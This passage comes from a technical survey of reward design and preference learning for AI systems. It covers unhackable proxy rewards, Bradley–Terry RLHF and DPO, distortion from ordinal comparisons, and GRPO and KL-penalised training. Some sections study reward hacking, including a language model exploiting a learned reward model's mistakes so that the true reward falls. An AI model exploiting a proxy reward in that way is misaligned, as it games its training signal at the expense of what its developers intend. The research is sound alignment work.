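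Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally: if the agent can choose any policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the space of visit counts, each function has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change of policy raises one function and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change this, because those sets still allow small changes in every direction.

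By the policy-ordering theorem, the only useful unhackable proxies for an unrestricted agent are the true reward function and versions of it changed only by shaping, redistribution and scaling.

For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, other unhackable proxies exist. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward function into one that reverses some pair of policies. A pair has to tie before it reverses, so the reward function at the first tie has not reversed any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the original theorem omits the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts for always working, tossing a coin and always resting lie on one line, so a reward function that ties any two of these policies ties all three.

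Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of plans has a utility function, but some rankings of a finite set of policies have no reward function. In an example equivalent to one from Skalse and colleagues, an agent starts in either of two rooms with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next. It has four deterministic policies: always left, always right, always stay, and always switch. When γ = 0.5, the average value of "always left" and "always right" is three quarters of the value of staying plus one quarter of the value of switching, so "always left" and "always right" can't both be better than the other two policies. Of the 24 possible strict orders of the four policies, only 12 come from a reward function.

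Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that unhackability is a very strict standard. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the only reversals are tiny or involve policies that no training process would find, so hackability shows only that optimising the proxy could do harm. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so.

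*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers an agent with the right rewards but a wrong model of the transition probabilities. With unrestricted policies, some pair of policies again has opposite rankings under the model and in reality, unless the two orders are identical or one of them ties every policy. The paper also shows what happens if we ignore small reversals.

Suppose, though, that a reversal counts only if both gaps in value exceed ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error, the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states. No such reversal is possible if 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is at most

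½(1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

With ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% is safe up to a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% up to 101 steps. Looking about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

### Changing the discount factor

The reward functions compared so far have shared a discount factor. If a designer changes that factor, a new reward function can at least keep the same policies optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that for any reward function and any two discount factors γ and γ*, some reward function has the same optimal policies at γ* as the original has at γ.

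Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and let V(s) be the highest value attainable from state s under the old discount factor. The new reward for s is V(s) minus the new discount factor γ* times the expected V of the next state under an optimal policy.

Turner (2022) shows in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that this can reorder the other policies. An agent starts in a hall that gives no reward. It can enter a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, enter an empty room and stay there, or walk down a corridor that leads back to the hall. With γ = 0.5, entering the room with the reward is best, and staying in the empty room ties with circling through the corridor and hall forever, since neither gives any reward.

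Moving to γ* = 0.9 changes the rewards to −0.8 for the hall, 0.2 for the paying room, 0 for the empty room and −0.4 for the corridor. Going to the paying room is still best, with a value of 1. But going to the empty room now has a value of −0.8, and walking in circles has a value of about −6.1 because the agent keeps returning to the hall.

Turner left open whether some other construction preserves the entire order. In the two-room example, the order of the four deterministic policies can be preserved. At discount factor γ, the average value of "always left" and "always right" is (1 + γ)/2 times the value of staying plus (1 − γ)/2 times the value of switching. Staying always has the larger weight, so the same 12 orders are possible at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The policies' values can't all be preserved, however. If staying is worth 4 and switching 0, the average value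 of "always left" and "always right" is 3 when γ = 0.5 but 3.8 when γ = 0.9.

### Ranking paths instead of policies

A reward function also ranks the paths an agent could follow. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) prove in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* that if the result of every action is certain, two reward functions that rank all paths the same way have the same optimal policies. This is because choosing actions then amounts to choosing a path, and the ranking determines which available path is best.

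The result fails when returns depend on chance, because an order-preserving change to the returns can then reverse a choice between actions, as squaring did with lotteries.

Two reward functions that rank every policy the same can still rank paths differently. In the example with rooms A, B and C, a step from A to B and a step from B to A both originally earned 0. Potential shaping changed these rewards to 4.5 and −5, which broke the tie between the two one-step paths without changing the order of the policies.

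Memarian and colleagues used their theorem to speed up learning. Their method ranks the paths an agent has tried by the original sparse reward, then trains a network to give a reward at every step so that the new rewards rank the paths the same way. The agent learns from these rewards, and the cycle repeats. On several simulated locomotion tasks, agents needed much less experience than with the sparse reward alone.

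In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) extended the theorem to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so rewards that rank its paths the same way give it the same best responses. The Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, therefore stay the same. The proof assumes that the other agents' policies are deterministic, so it doesn't strictly cover agents that act at random, as those in the experiments did.

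In those experiments, 8 to 32 agents had to navigate a crowded grid, and the environment delivered their rewards only every 20 steps. With 16 or 32 agents, the learned rewards produced better results than the delayed reward alone or hand-designed potential shaping. They had no advantage when the original reward arrived at every step.

Some agents also got stuck moving back and forth because the environment rewarded them for each step onto a waypoint. The theorem requires the learned reward to rank every path correctly, but training can cover only the paths that agents have tried. Agents that kept repeating the same few paths gave the reward network little to learn from, and its rewards then reinforced the repetition. Making the agents explore more reduced the problem.

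## 2025: What comparisons alone cannot tell a learner

Developers of language models also learn rewards from rankings made by people. Once a model has learned to predict text, people read two of its responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward function r(x, y) to these choices, where x is the prompt and y is the response. The developer then trains the model to earn a high average reward while keeping its behaviour close to the original. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

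Most developers fit the rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose y over z with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, applied to a choice between two responses.

A single comparison is ordinal. It shows which response to one prompt won, but not by how much. Training, however, is a choice between whole models, and a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss.

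### Two prompts and two developers

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm whose only data are comparisons of responses can always pick the best available model, however many comparisons it receives. The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree about which answer and which poem are better, but they value the improvements differently. (The numbers are invented.)

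| | Value of the better medical answer | Value of the better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers label every pair of responses the same way, so the algorithm receives the same data from each and returns the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

Gambles between responses to a single prompt wouldn't help. They would put the responses to each prompt on an interval scale, but each prompt would have its own unit, and the developers disagree about how those units compare. Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness result shows how much a full ranking of models would reveal. If a developer ranks all models, including those that respond at random, and the ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms, then some reward function represents it by adding up each model's expected reward over the prompts.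 Another reward function r′ represents the same ranking exactly when

r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x),

with a single positive number a for all prompts and a constant b(x) that can differ from prompt to prompt. As with the conjoint scales for bread and wine, the prompts share a unit but not a zero.

The comparisons therefore lack the shared unit. A person could help to supply it without naming any numbers, by saying whether they would rather have the better medical answer or the better poem. This choice compares two models, and the theorem excludes such comparisons from the data. The paper's subtitle, which says that alignment "needs cardinal human feedback", is a little stronger than the theorem.

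### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum used money as the shared unit. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and collected over 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset published by Anthropic. The labellers said naming a price took 6–10% longer than just choosing. In one judgment, a labeller put a price of 6.34 on getting a list of common data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another, the price was 0.13 for getting a more formal explanation of "nuclear family".

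In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. Each training method produced a mixture of the two models, and the method counted as right if its mixture gave the preferred model more weight. Training on prices was right in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% and 33.33%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller has no preference, which apparently happened 12 times. Without those ties, training on prices was right in 32 cases and DPO in 4.

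This is good evidence that stated prices contain information about trade-offs. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the test and expanded one that looked promising, so the result may look stronger than it should.

They also trained a full model, Mistral-7B, which was small even in 2025.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks two responses as the labeller did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
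| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

One would expect this pattern if prices shift training towards the differences that matter most. But both models did poorly, losing more than 94% of their Arena-Hard contests and ranking responses not much better than a coin toss. The results also depended heavily on how strongly training held the model to its starting point. Across three settings, the price-trained model's accuracy ranged from 34% to 65%. It never fell below DPO's at the same setting, but Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these scores.

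The prices have weaknesses. Labellers never actually paid them, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and real payments don't differ much. Labellers agreed on only about 67% of a small check set. Using money as the unit also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. To combine the labellers' prices, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which treats someone who cares a great deal about all the responses like someone who hardly cares.

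### Queries as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how much a learner can lose by having only comparisons in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They assume that a language model already has several strategies, such as answering directly or going back to check its work, and that further training only teaches it which strategy to use for which query. The model can't tell all queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for many of them. Choosing that strategy resembles an election in which the queries are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

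RLHF then acts like a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on every ballot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and each response can have any reward. Raising a response's reward improves the Bradley–Terry fit if the response wins more often than the model predicts, and worsens the fit if it wins less often. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins against a randomly drawn response therefore equals its actual share. The predicted share rises with the reward, so the rewards rank the responses by their share of wins, which is the Borda order.

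Zhao and colleagues give an example with three queries and three strategies. The utilities below are one choice that fits their conditions.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C is the best overall, but it isn't the best for any single query, and A wins the Borda count. Pooling the comparisons from the three queries gives fitted Bradley–Terry rewards of about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. These rewards would be the same if C were worth only 0.1 on every query, because that doesn't change any ranking. C's total would then be 0.3, and A would be the right choice.

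Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. With the utilities in the table, choosing A gives a ratio of 2.7/2 = 1.35. If C is worth 0.1 per query, choosing C gives 2/0.3, or about 6.7.

Zhao and colleagues prove that distortion can grow with the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons. A simplified version of their construction has 100 strategies and a model that treats all queries identically. The queries are split into ten equal groups. In each group, a different one of the first ten strategies ranks first, and the rest follow in a fixed order. At least one of those ten strategies must have a probability of at most 0.1, whatever probabilities the algorithm assigns.

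Suppose that queries in the neglected strategy's group gain 1 from it and nothing from any other, while all other queries gain 0.01 from every strategy. (Tiny adjustments make these utilities fit the rankings.) Always using the neglected strategy would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The algorithm averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, which is lower by a factor of about 5.7. With m strategies and √m groups, the factor is roughly √m/2 when m is large.

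The full proof also covers models that can tell some queries apart. It divides the queries into groups so that, however the model sorts the queries, each set the model treats alike still contains a similar mix of groups. This works when there are far more queries than strategies or distinctions the model can make.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real tasks may be much easier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to reconsider its reasoning, is a real example of strategy C, because it is often unnecessary but protects against mistakes. They asked Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the labeller, to compare two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the answer without backtracking for a substantial majority of the questions. This shows how comparisons could discourage a useful habit, though a language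 model's preferences are weak evidence of what human labellers would prefer.

A few numerical ratings would greatly reduce the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier result that distortion can be kept below a fixed constant with a number of ratings proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

### When labellers disagree

The voters in the election of strategies are queries, so it does not require people to disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the loss that comes from labellers with different preferences. In its model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes only one comparison, choosing y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where a larger β means more reliable choices.

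Suppose β = 5 and about 2.5% of people get utility 1 from response a and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.01 from every other response. A member of the minority chooses a over another response 99.3% of the time, and a member of the majority chooses the other response 51.2% of the time. If the minority's exact share is set to balance these rates, a wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another, so the data do not distinguish a from the rest, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response.

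The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves a person's chance of choosing a only about 39 times as far from one half, because σ flattens out. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, achieves this bound. The worst case for RLHF is about β or more, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point.

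Actual losses can be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one noiseless comparison per person, a case for which the theory gives no finite bound. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method, which can serve different groups different mixtures. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning did worse for that group than no learning. Every method had to stay fairly close to random serving, which limited how badly any could do.

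### What noisy choices reveal

Someone who trusts the Bradley–Terry model can reply that real choices are noisy and that the noise reveals strength of preference. If p is the probability that y beats z, the model implies

r(x, y) − r(x, z) = log(p/(1 − p)).

A response that wins 73% of the time is ahead by 1, and one that wins 88% of the time is ahead by 2. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time, which an experimenter can check.

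This reply avoids the theorem about the two developers by adding data. If their choices were noisy in this way, the first developer would pick the better poem only 73% of the time but the better medical answer almost always, and for the second these rates would be reversed. Gölz and colleagues agree that enough repeated choices by a single person would be sufficient to recover that person's utilities up to a constant. Pooling different people's choices loses this information, as the example with the 2.5% minority shows.

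Even for one person, the reply assumes that strength and noise are related the same way on every prompt. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that existing training methods typically use a single β for all prompts and annotators. Whitfill and Slocum answer that nearly 100% of the time, people would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry would then treat the two improvements as equally large.

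They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how often one option is chosen over the other. This seems less serious, because a reward function can pool evidence from similar pairs. It's also unclear whether their prices contradict the Bradley–Terry model. They object that the prices don't follow a logistic distribution, but the model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices, not a logistic spread of values across different pairs. Training on prices reduced the error in predicting held-out prices by 55.92% compared with training on choices, but some advantage is to be expected when the test also uses prices.

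Zhao and colleagues' deeper objection is that the learner has to know the relation between noise and utility in advance. Suppose the probability of choosing y over z is instead u(y)/(u(y) + u(z)). A response worth 3 then beats one worth 1 in 75% of choices, and a response worth 30 beats one worth 10 equally often. Multiplying all the utilities for one query by ten changes no choice probability, so the choices again fail to establish a shared unit across queries. Zhao and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

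We can't tell from choice frequencies which relation is right. If we define r as the logarithm of u, then σ(r(y) − r(z)) equals u(y)/(u(y) + u(z)), so the two models predict the same choice probabilities. Bradley–Terry recovers an interval scale from noisy comparisons, but treating that scale as a measure of value is a further assumption.

### Other sources of information about strength

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show that one noiseless comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of the response's numerical features and their weights are the same on every prompt. Under these assumptions, someone who chooses an accurate but clumsy answer over an elegant but careless one reveals something about how they would trade accuracy against elegance on other prompts.

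To see why, suppose we ask each person about two responses whose features differ in a random direction. We record that direction if the person prefers the first response and the opposite direction if they prefer the second. By symmetry, the records for people with a given vector of weights average to a positive multiple of that vector. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's vector has length 1, so the multiple is the same for everyone and the average record points in the direction of the average weights.

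The assumption about length sets how strongly each person cares, which comparisons can't reveal because someone with weights ten times as large would give the same answers. The method also requires that the researcher can choose pairs of responses that differ in any direction. Even then, one comparison per person doesn't show how unequally a response treats people. Two comparisons per person, or one in which the person also says whether their preference is strong, would reveal the whole distribution of preferences.

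The time people take to choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If everyone has the same threshold, a learner can recover the average strength of preference from choices and times together, even when each person is anonymous and chooses only once. They tested the method on 13,793 choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and compared its estimate with the average of the participants' individual preferences. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the method scored about 0.998 and Bradley–Terry scored 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, and standard datasets for training language models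 don't record response times.

Labellers can also say whether a response is slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits rewards to such grades and predicts about 85% of them to within one level. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested whether information about strength of preference improves a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Using agreement among four labellers as the measure of strength raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry. Using the labellers' own statements of strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

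## 2025 and 2026: Training methods that react to more than order

Comparisons don't determine how much better one response is than another. If a reward model ranks every response to a prompt correctly, whether the gaps between its scores matter depends on how the developer uses the scores. For example, a prompt might have three equally likely responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 1 and 4, which keeps the order.

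### Choosing and training by rank

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the model draws two samples from three equally likely responses. The worst response is kept only if both draws produce it, a chance of 1/9. The best is kept unless both draws miss it, a chance of 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, which leaves 1/3 for the middle one. Squaring the rewards, or transforming them in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change these chances. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

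Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. A positive affine transformation of the rewards leaves these results unchanged, but other order-preserving transformations can change them. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so GRPO does not push the middle response's probability up or down. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 have the same order but become −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so GRPO pushes the middle response's probability down.

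Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace these numbers with evenly spaced ones from −2 for the lowest reward to 2 for the highest. The three responses get −2, 0 and 2 on either scale. They argue that the order of the scores is more trustworthy than the gaps because reward models learn from comparisons. They trained language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat. On summarisation, the largest model reached GRPO's final reward in only 100 steps. At that point, a language model acting as judge preferred its summaries to those of the finished GRPO model 52% of the time.

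The margin is small, and ranks may not explain all of the speed-up. With eight responses per prompt, the evenly spaced numbers have a mean square of 12/7, or about 1.7, compared with 1 for GRPO. The updates are therefore larger, and as Choi and colleagues note, the model moves away from its starting point faster.

Ranks are also useful when the scale of a score is unknown. Goudet, Suire and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning*, search for the best values of many variables using only a score for each complete attempt. The update for an attempt depends on how many others in the batch scored higher, so an order-preserving transformation of the score changes nothing. (The "order" in the title refers to the order in which the algorithm sets the variables, not to the ranking of scores.) In a comparison with 503 other algorithms,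 theirs often did best on the larger problems after 10,000 attempts, though others were ahead after 1,000. Goudet and colleagues attribute much of this success to setting the variables in random order, so the result isn't strong evidence for using ranks.

### Training with a penalty for change

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and π(y) the probability that the trained model does. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

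KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which is zero if the two models are the same and positive otherwise. The developer chooses π to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the scaled rule again. A plan is now a whole model, its utility is its average reward, its impact is its divergence from the original, and R is 1/β.

To find the best model, define

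π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = log(π(y)/π\*(y)) + r(y)/β − log Z.

If we average this over π and substitute it into the objective, the rewards cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

Only the second part depends on π, and it is highest when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore the original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled to add up to 1.

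With β = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, three equally likely responses get weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Squaring the rewards changes them to 0, 1 and 4, so the weights become 1, 2.72 and 54.6 and the probabilities about 2%, 5% and 94%. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the model trained on the squared rewards gives the top-ranked response much more often.

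The reason is that training multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no effect, and multiplying every reward by a positive factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor. The factor must be the same for every prompt because β is. No other change to the rewards preserves the optimum, even if the developer can adjust β. In Whitfill and Slocum's result, these are also the changes that preserve a full ranking of models.

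The replacement theorem does not apply here because the plans are whole models, ranked by their average reward. Squaring the reward of each response can change that ranking, as it did with lotteries.

*Soft* best-of-n sampling connects ordinary best-of-n to the penalised optimum. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ). As λ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, where only the order of the rewards matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that if λ stays fixed and n grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the penalised optimum with β = λ, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

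A developer can also keep the penalty but remove the dependence on gaps between rewards. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each response's reward with its win rate, the chance that it beats a random response from the original model, counting a tie as half a win. The three responses have win rates of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 whether or not we square the rewards. The table gives the probabilities of the worst, middle and best responses under each procedure.

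| Procedure | Rewards 0, 1, 2 | Rewards 0, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two samples | 11%, 33%, 56% | 11%, 33%, 56% |
| Soft best of two, λ = 1 | 20%, 33%, 47% | 17%, 28%, 54% |
| Penalised training, β = 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 2%, 5%, 94% |
| Penalised training on win rates, β = 1 | 23%, 32%, 45% | 23%, 32%, 45% |

Training on the logarithm of the win rate teaches the model to imitate best-of-n sampling. If ties are rare and a response has win rate w, best-of-n multiplies its original probability by about nwⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 samples all have to be worse. Penalised training on log w, with penalty weight β, multiplies the original probability by a constant times w^(1/β), which gives the same distribution when β = 1/(n − 1).

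The drawback of win rates is that they discard the gaps between scores even when those gaps are accurate. They treat a prompt whose best response is slightly better than the others the same as one whose best response is far better.

### Training for the best of k attempts

People often let a model try a problem several times, for example by generating k programs and keeping the one that passes the most tests. Ordinary training may not suit this use. It can improve the first attempt by concentrating on solutions the model already finds often, but reduce the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts. Researchers call this sharpening.

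One remedy is to train for the expected reward of the best of k attempts, with the same penalty as before. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that this has the same optimum as ordinary penalised training on the transformed reward

S(r) = k ∫ F(t)ᵏ⁻¹ dt,

where the integral runs over all values of t up to r, and F(t) is the probability that an attempt by the optimal model earns at most t.

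Raising the reward of one attempt from t to slightly above t raises the best reward only if the other k − 1 attempts all earned t or less, which has probability F(t)ᵏ⁻¹. The formula multiplies this by k because a change to the model affects all k attempts. S is strictly increasing on the rewards that the model can earn, so it preserves their order. It also gets steeper as r rises, because a higher reward is more likely to be the best of the k.

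In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, k = 2 and β = 1, the optimal model gives the three responses with probabilities of about 17.5%, 24.8% and 57.7%. F is therefore 0.175 between rewards 0 and 1, and 0.423 between 1 and 2. The transformed rewards are 0, then 2 × 0.175 = 0.35, then 0.35 + 2 × 0.423, or about 1.19. Ordinary penalised training on these values gives the same three probabilities. The best response has a probability of about 58%, compared with 67% under ordinary training on the original rewards, because the model has two chances to produce it.

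Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the rewards. Training for the best of k also depends on their sizes, because it maximises the average of the best reward. Squaring the original rewards would therefore change both S and the optimum.

If each attempt simply succeeds or fails, S multiplies the reward for success by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the optimal model's chance of success on that prompt. With k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 when p = 0.1 and 0.004 when p = 0.9, so training concentrates on hard problems. For any one prompt, the multiplier only rescales the reward. Its entire effect comes from changing how much rewards on different prompts count relative to each other, which comparisons of responses to the same prompt don't capture. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the multiplier, so Matrenok and colleagues recommend applying the multiplier after the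 division.

They tested the result on competition mathematics. One method trained on the transformed reward and needed one new response per problem at each step. The other, PKPO, optimised the best of k directly and needed k new responses. The table shows how often at least one of k attempts solved a problem from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

| Model | k | Before training | Transformed reward | PKPO |
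|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 2 | 50.9% | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 4 | 63.2% | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 38.3% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 54.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% |

The methods are within half a percentage point of each other in every row, as expected from the theorem. Matrenok and colleagues used these same problems to pick the best version of each trained model, so all the trained scores are probably a little high. On newer and harder problems from the 2026 AIME competition, training with k above 1 usually improved single-attempt scores less than ordinary training did, but improved scores more when the model had many attempts.

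The transformed reward saves computation during training. Over 1,000 steps, it required 128,000 new responses, while PKPO required 256,000 for k = 2 and 512,000 for k = 4. But estimating the multipliers first requires 30 responses from the original model for each of 7,500 problems, or 225,000 in all. For a single run, this brings the total to 353,000, which is more than PKPO required for k = 2. Generating the initial responses took only half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run, and later runs can reuse them.

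Thirty responses also give a poor estimate on hard problems. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, a problem with no successes in 30 gets a multiplier of 4, and one with a single success gets about 0.36.

The experiments on writing code started with the share of tests passed as the reward, then replaced it with the share of the original model's responses that scored no higher. The replacement depends only on the order of the scores, and it has an explicit solution that doesn't require knowing the optimal model in advance. The pattern was the same as in mathematics.

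### Why a correct ranking can train a model slowly

The gaps between rewards also affect how fast training progresses. Training adjusts a model by comparing the rewards of responses the model is likely to give. If those rewards are nearly equal, the adjustments are tiny, even if they rank the responses correctly.

Suppose a model gives two responses with probability 49.5% each and a third, better one with probability 1%. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of about 0.27. Lowering the middle reward to 0.1 keeps the order and the range but reduces the variance to 0.04, because the two likely responses now score almost the same.

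Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. In a simplified setting where the model has a separate adjustable number for each response, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training is fast with the inaccurate model because it gives a high reward to a single good response. Because variance depends on which responses are likely, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

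For their main experiment, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its rankings. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept responses in the same order but separated them less. After putting all seven rewards on a common scale, they used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The table shows four of the rewards, measured on the model's responses before this training.

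| Reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, highest variance | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned, lowest variance | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, compressed | 100% | 0.111 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate learned models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned model worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the learned models and could fall, as the language model exploited their mistakes.

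After one pass, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. Accuracy had a negative correlation (−0.28 on the model's own responses), but that figure comes from a handful of rewards, including one deliberately made accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant raises their variance but doesn't seem to help. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, it left the trends unchanged, probably because it also amplifies the noise in each update. An order-preserving change in the relative gaps between rewards did slow training. Updates built from ranks should avoid this problem, since compressing the rewards doesn't change their ranks.

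### When two training signals or objectives are the same

Some methods score each token (a word or part of a word) instead of the whole response. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, ask when such a score can substitute for a token's true value, meaning the average final outcome if the model picks that token and then continues as usual. They show that the score must do more than rank the tokens correctly.

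Suppose three possible next tokens have true values of 0, 1 and 2, but scores of 0, 1 and 4. Moving 5 percentage points of probability away from the middle token, with 2 going to the best and 3 to the worst, changes the average true value by 0.02 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.01 and the average score by 0.02 × 4 − 0.05 × 1 = +0.03. Training on the score would therefore favour this small change, even though it lowers the average true value.

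This can be ruled out only if every small shift of probability changes the two averages in the same proportion. As in the uniqueness result for expected utility, that requires the score to be a positive affine transformation of the true value.

Nguyen and colleagues scored each token by how much more likely it was after a helpful hint than after a misleading one. These scores failed in a more basic way on mathematics problems, where they separated correct from incorrect solutions no better than chance. Training with them gave 24% to 34% accuracy, compared with 64% for training on final answers alone. In biology, where the hint was the correct answer, the scores did track success, and accuracy rose by about 27%. Neither experiment tested whether a score with the right order but the wrong gaps does harm in practice.

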